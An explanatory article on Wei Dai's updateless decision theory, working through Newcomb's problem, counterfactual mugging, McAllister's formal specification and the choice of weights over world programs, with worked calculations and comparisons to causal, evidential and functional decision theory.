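# Updateless decision theory with preferences over programs and their execution histories

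## Decisions seen as the output of a program

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, is a theory of how a rational agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Dai treated the agent as a computer program and its decision as the program's output. The agent has preferences about how certain programs run, and it chooses its output so that they run as it prefers.

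Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have access to your own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all your memories and sensory data. You must return a string Y. Dai remarks that "run S" doesn't answer how you should choose Y, because the question is what S ought to be. He therefore asks the narrower question of what follows if S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z.

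A program is a list of instructions that a computer can carry out, such as "read a number, double it, print the result". One program may call another as a subroutine, which means that it gives the other program an input, waits for the output and uses it. For example, a payroll program calls a tax program with a salary and subtracts the tax it returns. An execution history is the complete record of one way a program could run, including the intermediate steps. One history of the payroll program is "salary 3,000, tax 600, pay 2,400". If the tax program had returned 500, the history would have ended with "pay 2,500".

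When S outputs Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y where it could have received Z. Anyone who knows such a program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y, and he adds a wider class, logical consequences, to cover programs that never call S but contain something mathematically equivalent or related to it. He treats the physical universe as another program, a world program, which calls S wherever the agent is located in it. Dai concedes that two large problems remain open. One is how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about a program, and the other is how an agent should handle mathematical facts that it has not worked out. For the second, he assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities.

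Once the agent has probabilities, it can compare outputs by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If each dollar counts as one unit, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 5. Dai keeps the usual rule that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, but only as a placeholder until someone finds the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

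He leaves out an explicit step of Bayesian updating, in which an agent eliminates the possibilities that its evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, the chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. Once a red ball has been removed, the updated chance is 4/9. A policy, a term used below, maps every possible input to an output. For example, "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and "take the umbrella" is one of its outputs.

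### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The standard test for theories of this kind is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

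| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, yet nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. At that accuracy, a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while a two-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

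The two lines of reasoning use different probabilities, and this difference defines the two main theories. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, P(state | act), which is the probability of state and act together divided by the probability of the act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act, counting only the act's effects. The prediction has already been made, so the choice cannot change the contents of the box. If q is the probability that the million is already inside, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, for any q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits the distinction to Allan Gibbard and William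 Harper, who drew it in 1978 by developing a suggestion from Robert Stalnaker.

Causal theorists know that their agents end up with less money than one-boxers. They reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case which rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer facing a perfect predictor would have done better by taking both boxes. Some also grant that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, but hold that the act of one-boxing is still irrational when the time comes. This concession is relevant to Dai's question because asking what S should be is asking about a disposition from the start, and a program cannot later choose against its own code.

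Evidential decision theory also has problems. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether the scandal is real, sends a demand for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this scheme in the message. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, whereas refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so it pays.

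But paying has no effect on the scandal. An agent disposed to pay gets the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal. Causal decision theory correctly refuses to pay.

### When the predictor has the source code

Suppose the agent at the boxes is the program S, and the predictor has a copy of its code. The predictor can run S on the same input that S will later receive and fill the opaque box according to the result. S then runs twice, once in the predictor's machine and once in front of the boxes. If the code is deterministic, the same input must give the same output both times, so two of the four outcomes in the table, $0 and $1,001,000, are impossible. S gets $1,000,000 if it returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both".

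The arithmetic alone will not persuade a causal theorist, since the choice at the boxes still causes nothing in the past. The disagreement is about what to vary when comparing options. Causal decision theory varies the physical act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the prediction. Dai varies the output of S, and everything that depends on S varies with it. Soares and Fallenstein contrast the physical output of the agent's hardware with the logical output of its decision algorithm. If S really makes the decision, varying the act while holding the prediction fixed amounts to supposing that the same program gives two different outputs for the same input.

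The predictor could study S's code and prove what S will return, rather than run it line by line. The prediction would still depend on S's output, even though S is not run a second time. The predictor also doesn't have to be perfect. If its accuracy is a, whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000a and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000a, so one-boxing is better when a exceeds 0.5005. Programmers who know their system well could plausibly predict its choice with that accuracy.

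An agent can approach the same result without giving up causal decision theory. If it knows the predictor may be simulating it, it cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and if it is the simulation, its choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines this argument and the bolder suggestion that the agent should count itself as possibly an entity in the predictor's mind even when the predictor does not literally simulate it. (The "ex ante optimal" policy is the best one to fix in advance, which in Newcomb's problem is to one-box.) Dai's agent does not need to determine which of the two runs it is, because it chooses one output for every call to S with input X.

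### What "updateless" means

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the second box is full before choosing. The predictor puts the million in that box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box upon seeing it full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this case to isolate updatelessness, the property that gave Dai's theory its name.

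An agent that sees the million and updates on it rules out every world in which the box is empty. It then compares a certain $1,000,000 with a certain $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. Causal and evidential agents both do this, because the evidential agent can learn nothing more about a box it can see into. A 99% accurate predictor almost always foresees this choice and leaves the box empty, so such agents get $11,000 on average. If they could bind themselves before the prediction to one-box on seeing the million, they would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, where the last term is the $1,000 they are free to take when the million is missing. Either kind of agent would accept this binding commitment if offered it in time.

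An updateless agent gets the $990,010 without any commitment. When it sees the full box, it still evaluates its output by the weights it gave to the possible worlds at the outset, including worlds where the box is empty. In those worlds too, what the predictor did depended on what S returns for the input "the box is full". Across all the worlds, "one box" is the better output. It seems strange for an agent to see a million dollars and not reason from the fact that it is there, and Soares and Fallenstein admit this of a similar case. Anyone who thinks a choice should serve the agent in its current situation will say that it has thrown away $1,000. The defence is that agents who would take the extra $1,000 rarely see a full box.

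The agent still uses its input, and in ordinary cases it chooses as a Bayesian would. Suppose it cares about two world programs, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and only the second ever calls S with the input that has just arrived. A Bayesian would delete the first program and raise the second's weight to 1. Dai's agent keeps both weights unchanged. But if nothing in the first program depends on what S returns for this input, that program adds the same constant to the score of every output, so the second program alone determines the ranking and the agent makes the same choice as the Bayesian. The two methods can lead to different choices only when a world that the input seems to rule out still depends on the output.

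Dai illustrates the ordinary case with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one at a time, calls S before each draw for the probability of red, and scores the answers logarithmically, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. S maximizes its average score over all possible orders of the balls by returning the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. These are the same probabilities a Bayesian would reach by updating on each draw, although S never updates.

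A theory can choose by the original weights without treating the decision as a program's output, and vice versa. MacDermott and colleagues classify several theories by which of these ideas they include. Their third test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

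| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Evidential | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless evidential | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The last row shows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017 and which is closely related to Dai's theory. The third row shows a causal agent that does not update and chooses a rule for acting instead of a single act. These changes are enough for it to one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast depends on the rule. It fails only in the problem with the copy, where one agent's rule has no physical influence on the other's. To cooperate there, it must also recognize that both rules are the output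 of a single program. Dai's theory has no row of its own. MacDermott and colleagues think that it and functional decision theory intend the same notion of dependence, but they add that the two are hard to compare while neither has a full formal definition.

### Origins

The theory took shape on LessWrong within about a year. On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem in which a trustworthy predictor asks an agent for $100 after a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, an agent willing to pay would have received $10,000. Dai's post followed on 13 August but did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, he later described an e-mail he wrote in March 2006 as an early form of the idea. On 18 February 2010 he published a revision, UDT1.1, in which the agent selects a whole policy, and the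 2009 version became UDT1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both in formal notation. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing policies to the philosopher David Gauthier's 1994 work, and they credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that the algorithm's output is the thing to vary.

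## The formal specification and a first calculation

Before an agent of the 2009 kind, UDT1, can choose anything, someone has to write down five things. McAllister lists them as follows:

- a sequence of world programs P1, P2, and so on, which are the programs the agent has preferences about;
- a set of inputs that S might receive and a set of outputs that it might return, where X stands for one input and Y for one output;
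- for each world program, a set of execution histories that the program might produce, as far as the agent or its writers know;
- a utility function U, which takes a vector E = (E1, E2, ...) containing one history for each program and returns a number;
- a mathematical intuition M, which takes X, Y and E and returns the probability that every program would run as E describes if S returned Y on receiving X.

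M has to behave like a probability. For each pair of X and Y, the numbers M(X, Y, E) cannot be negative, and over all the vectors E they must sum to 1. When an input X arrives, the agent takes each output Y in turn and computes its expected utility:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every vector E

It then returns the Y with the highest total. (In UDT1.1, M takes a complete policy in place of X and Y.)

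Dai wrote the probability as P with a subscript Y, and one reader of *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked how the choice of Y could affect the sum, since both factors seemed to depend on E alone. It can because each output has its own probability distribution over the same vectors. McAllister's notation makes this explicit by including Y as an argument of M. Y is not an argument of U, so an output is good or bad only through the histories it makes likely.

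M must supply a distribution for every output, including those that S never returns. M(X, Y, E) therefore can't always be the ordinary conditional probability of E given that S returns Y. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, and that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every action except the one it takes. McAllister's definition doesn't include a method for finding the values of M. It also doesn't require M to have the source code of the world programs, although McAllister believes that Dai generally assumes M has it. M only needs enough information about the programs to assign the probabilities.

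Of Dai's two open problems, mathematical uncertainty concerns M, and the translation of preferences concerns the programs and U. The expected-utility sum is his placeholder. He also described the search through every output as a simplification, and expected a real agent to find the best Y by a quicker method. A quicker method matters because the number of vectors grows fast as programs are added. Twenty programs with two possible histories each have 2^20 = 1,048,576 vectors, and M must assign a probability to each for every pair of input and output.

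### Counterfactual mugging as two programs

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, Nesov's problem about the predictor that asks for $100 after a coin toss. The predictor's usual name is Omega. Nesov's own telling puts the request on tails, whereas Dai's code puts it on heads, and everything below follows Dai. Lightly reworded, his code is:

```
program P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is "heads":
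        if S("heads") returns "give", subtract 100
    if coin is "tails":
        if Predict(S, "heads") returns "give", add 10,000
```

The coin can take two values, so there are two world programs, P("heads") and P("tails"). Dai weights each by 0.5 and sets the utility of a history to the final balance in dollars. P("heads") ends with $0 if S gives and $100 if S refuses. P("tails") ends with $10,100 if the predictor's output is "give" and $100 otherwise. Each program has two possible histories, so there are four possible vectors containing one history from each program.

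| S on "heads" | Predictor's output | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | give | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| give | refuse | $0 | $100 | 50 |
| refuse | give | $100 | $10,100 | 5,100 |
| refuse | refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

S receives only one input and has two possible outputs, so M consists of eight numbers. If the predictor is perfect, M assigns probability 1 to the first row for the output "give" and to the last row for "refuse", and the other six numbers are zero. Giving therefore has an expected utility of 5,050 and refusing has 100, so S returns "give". The third row has a higher utility than either, but its probability is zero under both outputs.

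The difference between the two scores is 4,950, which is the expected gain that *Counterfactual Mugging* calculates for someone waiting for the toss. Although paying scores 5,050, an agent that has received "heads" and pays will have nothing, and it can work this out for itself. Nesov stipulates that paying changes nothing else in reality, and he ends by asking whether paying counts as winning at all. An agent that had known of the deal in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. It would then have an ordinary reason to pay, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. In Nesov's problem, the agent hears of the deal too late to sign such a contract. Dai's agent pays anyway, because the quantities in its calculation are the same after the toss as before it.

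### A predictor that makes mistakes

Dai leaves out the code of the predictor. He says only that S should pay if M makes the prediction "give" more likely by a large enough margin when S pays than when it refuses. The table is enough to find the margin. Let p be the probability that the predictor outputs "give" if S pays, and let q be the probability that it outputs "give" if S refuses. Then:

EU(give) = 5,050p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 5,000p

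EU(refuse) = 5,100q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 5,000q

Paying is better when 50 + 5,000p > 100 + 5,000q, or p − q > 0.01. With equal weights on heads and tails, this threshold is the $100 cost divided by the $10,000 prize.

If the predictor is right with the same probability a whether S pays or refuses, then p = a and q = 1 − a, and paying is better when a exceeds 0.505. At 90% accuracy, the figure Soares and Fallenstein use for programmers who know an agent's inner workings, paying scores 4,550 and refusing 600.

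A predictor's good track record doesn't give S a reason to pay unless p and q differ. Suppose that 95% of agents would pay and that a predictor outputs "give" for everyone. It is right about 95% of agents, but p and q are both 1. Paying then scores 5,050 and refusing scores 5,100, so S should keep its money.

Both p and q are probabilities that M assigns, so they can lie between 0 and 1 even if the predictor's code is deterministic and never makes a mistake. An agent that has the code but hasn't worked out what it returns must do the same calculation as an agent facing an unreliable predictor.

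The threshold also depends on the weights and the utility function. If heads had a weight of 0.9 and tails 0.1, paying would cost 0.9 × 100 = 90 and bring in 0.1 × 10,000 × (p − q), so p − q would have to exceed 0.09. Dai's assumption that utility equals dollars also matters, since the $100 is all the agent has on heads. If the weights were equal and utility were the square root of the agent's balance, the agent would lose 10 units on heads by paying and could gain about 90.5 on tails, which would raise the threshold to about 0.11.

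Adding a world program can reverse the answer. A reader of Nesov's post proposed "No-mega", a predictor that asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Give No-mega's world a weight of w, and give each of Omega's two worlds (1 − w)/2. If all the predictions are perfect, paying scores 5,050(1 − w) + 100w and refusing scores 100(1 − w) + 10,100w, so paying scores higher only if w is below about 0.33. Another reader replied that a predictor with the opposite payments is about as likely as No-mega, in which case the two roughly cancel. That may be a reasonable view of the weights, but the person who writes the specification has to supply it, because the decision rule does not.

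### Where updating would have entered

S does this calculation after receiving the input "heads". A Bayesian agent in its place would first remove P("tails") and raise the weight of P("heads") from 0.5 to 1. Paying would then score 0 and refusing 100, so the agent would refuse. In the comments on Dai's post, Yudkowsky said that his own timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, could not handle this step, because the agent's probability for heads is no longer 0.5 once it has seen the coin. Dai replied that his agent skips this update, and he credited the idea to Nesov.

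In McAllister's notation, no input can change the weights because they are part of U, and X is not an argument of U. X does appear in M, where it identifies the call to S whose output is Y. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* similarly describes an evidential agent as maximizing expected utility conditional on its action and its observations, and UDT1 as dropping the observations. The agent still uses its input to specify the action, since it considers giving $100 on the input "heads" in particular rather than on every occasion.

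MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent does not get the updateless result by choosing a policy instead of a single act if it still conditions on its observations. In counterfactual mugging, with the weight of P("tails") at zero, the policy of giving on heads is worth 0 and the policy of refusing on heads is worth 100, the same values as the two acts.

Two requirements that economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism conflict in this problem. Dynamic consistency, as Galanis defines it, means that a plan that was optimal at the outset stays optimal as information comes in. Consequentialism, in the economists' sense, means that preferences after an event do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. An agent can ordinarily satisfy both by updating. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating,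 since an agent that updates will normally carry out the plan it would have chosen at the start. But in counterfactual mugging the payoff on tails depends on what the agent does on heads, and an agent that updates abandons the plan, so the usual argument for updating counts against updating here. Dai's agent keeps to the plan and gives up consequentialism. Anyone who thinks consequentialism is more basic can reply as causal theorists do about one-boxing, and approve of a binding commitment before the toss but not of paying after it.

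The wiki entry also works out when the older theories would accept such a commitment. An evidential agent would agree to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell, provided it regards its decision as strongly correlated with Omega's simulation. A causal agent would agree only before Omega scans it to build the simulation, because a later commitment has no effect on the copy. Updating on the coin is therefore the only obstacle for the evidential agent. The causal agent would refuse even if it had not yet seen the coin, once the scan was complete. (Both results assume that the agent gives no weight to being the simulation itself.)

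*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that poses the same problem without Omega. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability r that the card is high. Alice loses r² dollars, and Bob's payoffs reward an honest estimate. When Alice's card is low, showing it seems best, since r will then be 0 and she will lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, r stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

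A UDT1 agent playing for Alice would treat the low deal and the high deal as two world programs, each with weight 0.5. On the input "low", the output "show" scores −0.50 and "hide" scores −0.25, so the agent hides the card, whereas a player who updates on the low card shows it.

### Programs that the output does not affect

As in the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent can leave out any program that its output does not affect. This shortcut is safe when U is a weighted sum with one term for each program:

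EU(Y) = w1 × EU1(Y) + w2 × EU2(Y) + ...

where w1 is the weight of P1 and EU1(Y) is the expected utility of P1's history if S returns Y. If S's output does not affect P2, the second term is a constant and drops out of the comparison. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum, as a Bayesian would, multiplies every difference between outputs by the same positive number and leaves the ranking as it was.

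This also answers a question that another reader put to Dai, about inputs that make one program more likely than another without ruling either out. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Splitting each possibility by the result of the toss gives four world programs:

| | Lands heads | Lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% coin | 0.45 | 0.05 |
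| 10% coin | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the input is "heads" and nothing in the tails programs depends on what S returns for that input, only the weights of 0.45 and 0.05 affect the choice. Their ratio is 9 to 1, the same ratio a Bayesian would reach by updating on heads, but the agent doesn't change any weights.

Dai allows a program to be ignored only if it never calls S with the current input and is logically independent of S's output. The second condition is needed in counterfactual mugging because P("tails") does not directly call S("heads"). It passes S to the predictor, which might run S or analyse its code in some other way. An agent that searched only for direct calls would discard P("tails") and, like the Bayesian, compare 0 with 100 and refuse to pay.

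Even a program that meets both conditions can matter if U is not a weighted sum. Suppose P1 prints a digit that does not depend on S, P2 prints S's output, and the agent's utility is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The best output for S is then the digit to which M assigns the highest probability of being printed by P1.

### A checklist for a complete specification

The following questions test whether a proposed specification contains everything the rule needs.

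1. Could someone run every world program, including its subroutines? Dai's version of counterfactual mugging fails this test, because it omits the predictor's code. That is why p and q had to come in as assumptions.
2. Would any program missing from the list reverse the choice? No-mega would, at a weight of more than about a third.
3. Does the set of inputs cover every situation in which S might have to choose? *Embedded Agency* warns that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.
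4. Does each world program do something definite with every output? Dai's does, since it treats any string other than "give $100" as a refusal.
5. Does U assign a number to every vector, including those the author expects never to occur? The two middle rows of the mugging table were irrelevant until the predictor could make mistakes.
6. For each input and output, do the probabilities in M sum to 1, and does M give probability zero to any history in which S returns something else for that input? If M put some probability on the third row for the output "give", the agent would count $100 that it had just handed over.
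7. Do the weights stay the same for every input? If they vary with X, the agent is updating.
8. Is there always a best output, and a rule for ties? When p − q is exactly 0.01, paying and refusing score the same, and McAllister's rule does not choose between them. With infinitely many outputs there may be no highest score at all, for instance if S can name any whole number and a larger one always pays more.

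## Choosing which programs to care about

The world programs in the examples so far are a few lines long, with the calls to S written in by hand. If the agent has preferences about the physical world, P is the universe itself, as Dai suggests in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and P calls S wherever a machine runs the agent's code. A preference that a certain forest should survive, for example, becomes a preference about the execution history of P.

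When the agent receives X, it finds every place where P calls S with X, and returns the output that leads to the execution history of P it most prefers. Since X includes all the agent's memories, few places will match, often only one. If P calls S with X in room 3 and again in room 7, the agent counts the effects in both rooms. It needs no separate belief about which room it is in, just as it needs none about whether it is the predictor's copy in Newcomb's problem.

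In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, asks which bets she should take. At each waking, she might be offered a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The world program for heads calls S("awake") once, and the one for tails calls it twice. Accepting scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0, so she is indifferent, as someone who gave heads a probability of 1/3 would be. If the researchers settled the bet only once, however often she accepted it, she would be indifferent at even odds. Heads and tails each have weight 0.5 in both cases, and only the number of losing bets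 on tails differs.

### One program or a list of candidates

A single program is enough only if the designer knows which program the universe is. Otherwise, Dai says, the designer has to specify preferences for every program that the universe might be. Suppose there are three candidate theories of physics, each corresponding to a program, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Whether these weights express beliefs or degrees of caring depends on how one reads the utility function. If X records an experimental result that the first theory rules out, the first program never calls S with X, and the agent can normally ignore that program. The agent finds out which universe it is in by checking which programs call it with its current input.

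A finite list can leave out the true physics. The agent may then receive an input X that no program on the list passes to S. Unless some program on the list depends on the output in another way, every output scores the same and the rule gives no guidance. The result could be worse if one wrong program passed X to S for some unlikely reason, such as a fault that fills the agent's memory with false records. The agent would then choose its output entirely for its effects in that program's world.

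### All programs, with more weight on shorter ones

A list of all programs includes every universe that a program can calculate, but it needs a rule for weighting the programs. The usual rule, taken from the universal prior, weights each program by the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2^−n for a program of n bits. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines the measure of a string as the probability that a given universal machine, a computer that can run any program, outputs the string when its program is random.

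A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 13-bit program has an eighth of that, 1/8,192. If only one 10-bit program and four 13-bit programs print a certain string, the string's measure is 12/8,192, or about 0.0015. The universal prior is a distribution over strings, but Dai's agent needs weights for programs, so the agent can use 2^−n directly.

The weights must also have a finite sum. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if all of them were programs, the weights for each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Matolcsi makes the weights fall somewhat faster with length, and dividing each by n² would be enough. Another solution is to require that no program be the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1. The factor of 8 above applies to this second solution.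 Dividing by n² instead would raise it to about 13.5.

Length weights favor simple laws. A program in which the sun rises every day until 1 June, and then stops rising, needs extra code for the exception. If that code takes 30 bits, the program has about a billionth of the weight of the program without it.

But a program's length depends on the machine. Two world programs, A and B, might take 10 and 13 bits on a universal machine V. We can then build a machine W that reads one bit, runs B if the bit is 0, and passes the remaining bits to V if it is 1. W is universal too, because it can run everything that V runs.

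| World program | Shortest version on V | Weight | Shortest version on W | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 11 bits | 1/2,048 |
| B | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 bit | 1/2 |

A has 8 times the weight of B on V, but B has 1,024 times the weight of A on W. Matolcsi gives the example of a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On some universal machine, a very short program encodes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room. Defenders of the prior reply that changing the machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, and that predictions converge with unlimited evidence. Matolcsi answers that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to open the door.

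The defense is even weaker for an updateless agent. An agent that updates can recover from a poor choice of machine because evidence eliminates programs. Dai's agent gets the same benefit only when the eliminated programs do not depend on its output. No-mega, a predictor that rewards anyone who would refuse to pay Omega, depends on that output however much the agent learns about Omega. If the designer picked a machine on which the program for No-mega's world is short enough to have more than about a third of the weight, no observation would lead the agent to pay Omega.

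Length weights also do not guarantee a finite expected utility. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* discusses people behind numbered doors, with each person's utility discounted by the number of bits it takes to specify the door. If utilities double with each extra bit, every door contributes the same amount and the total is infinite. The total is still infinite if everyone becomes a million times better off, so it cannot rank the two cases. The same would happen with programs if the best history of an n-bit program had a utility of 2^n.

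### Locating the observer, and simulations

Solomonoff induction assumes that some program produced a person's observations, and it uses length weights to predict them. Matolcsi argues that the shortest such program would contain the laws of nature and a pointer to that person's place in the universe. The pointer might specify the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which he believes is man-made, and then give a distance and a time from it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an observer whose pointer is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. People would then have reason to expect that they live somewhere easy to describe, but Matolcsi's own location doesn't seem to him to be easy to describe. He thinks a different formalism may solve this problem.

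Dai's specification avoids a penalty for the length of the pointer needed to locate a person, because it assigns weight to P as a whole and the agent finds the calls to S by examining P. Two people in one universe are in the same program, so the same weight applies to both. The designer still has to decide how much each of them matters, but does so in U. UDASSA, in contrast, keeps the pointer penalty because it applies the universal distribution to conscious observers themselves. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* credits Dai with first articulating that idea as well.

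The objection from simulations is harder to avoid. Humanity seems to live in the millennium in which a species either spreads to many planets or dies out, and biological minds at that stage use a tiny share of a universe's resources. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that some advanced civilization uses a billionth of its resources to simulate such minds. Matolcsi reckons that the simulated minds would still vastly outweigh the biological ones. Simulating one person making one decision takes little compute, so simulations of this kind may be the most common. Their owners could then influence the predictions of anyone who reasons with the prior. Paul Christiano made an argument of this type, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds examples.

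Dai's agent doesn't have to estimate the chance that it is in a simulation, because each simulation that calls S with X is one more place where its output takes effect. A simulation drops out of the comparison if it stops after the decision and nobody uses the result, but it still counts if its owners act on the answer. Suppose output a is better than b by 10 units in programs with a total weight of 0.9, and simulators in programs with a total weight of 0.01 arrange for b to be better by 1,000 units. The weighted advantage is 9 for a and 10 for b, so the agent outputs b, as the simulators wanted.

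Matolcsi thinks the choice of machine, the restriction to computable universes and the problem of simulations affect every formal prior he can think of. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he gives mathematical simplicity only about 0.1% of the weight when deciding which worlds to care about, and spreads the rest over informal standards such as how dramatic a world is. But the world around him seems to obey simple laws, and he estimates that about 99% of his influence on what he values still comes through simple worlds. He admits that he more or less made these numbers up.

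### All mathematical structures

The largest domain Dai considers is the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. The agent would then have preferences over mathematics itself. Dai suggests a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory. The agent would "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about. It could not make 7 even, because whether 7 is even does not depend on what S returns.

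Dai recommends this as the default setting for a general decision theory. Nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and people may also have preferences about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. The drawback is that both of his open problems then arise in their most general form. The agent must handle uncertainty in every branch of mathematics, and someone must turn vague human preferences into exact ones about mathematical objects.

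Length-weighted programs cover less than this, because they leave out every universe that no program can compute. Matolcsi takes an example from an old post by Dai. Aliens who have proved trustworthy and benevolent announce that they own a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so a prior over computable universes gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero. Evidence cannot change this, because a program with a stored table of answers could produce any finite set of correct answers. The agent would always act for the worlds where the aliens have such a table.

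Dai suggested, in a comment on Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, replacing the universal machine with machines that can consult an oracle. The agent could then care about some structures further up the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions about whole numbers by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" they require. But he said he did not know how to get an updateless agent to care about all possible mathematical structures.

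### Recognizing a person or a diamond

Even with a settled list of programs, U has to assign numbers to their histories. The history of a physics program might record field values at points in space, with no entry for "person" or "diamond". Dai's translation of people's preferences into U has to be faithful, meaning that the output that is best under U is also best under those preferences.

One of Dai's readers compared the agent to engineering software, which can work out whether a building will stand because someone can enter the laws of mechanics and the plan. People can act on their preferences but can't state them fully enough to enter them into a program. The reader concluded that computers have the power to solve the problem, but ordinary programming offers no way to get the problem statement from human minds into them.

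Kosoy's post describes one form a solution might take. She argues that human preferences concern an "innate" model of reality, which people inherit or acquire in early childhood and which consists mostly of humans, their emotions and their interactions. An updateless agent could care about anything that a short program can decode into this model. The designer must then choose the decoding, and changing it can multiply the weights by up to roughly 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program that makes the change. For K = 20 that is about a million, so the choice of decoding can matter as much as the choice of universal machine.

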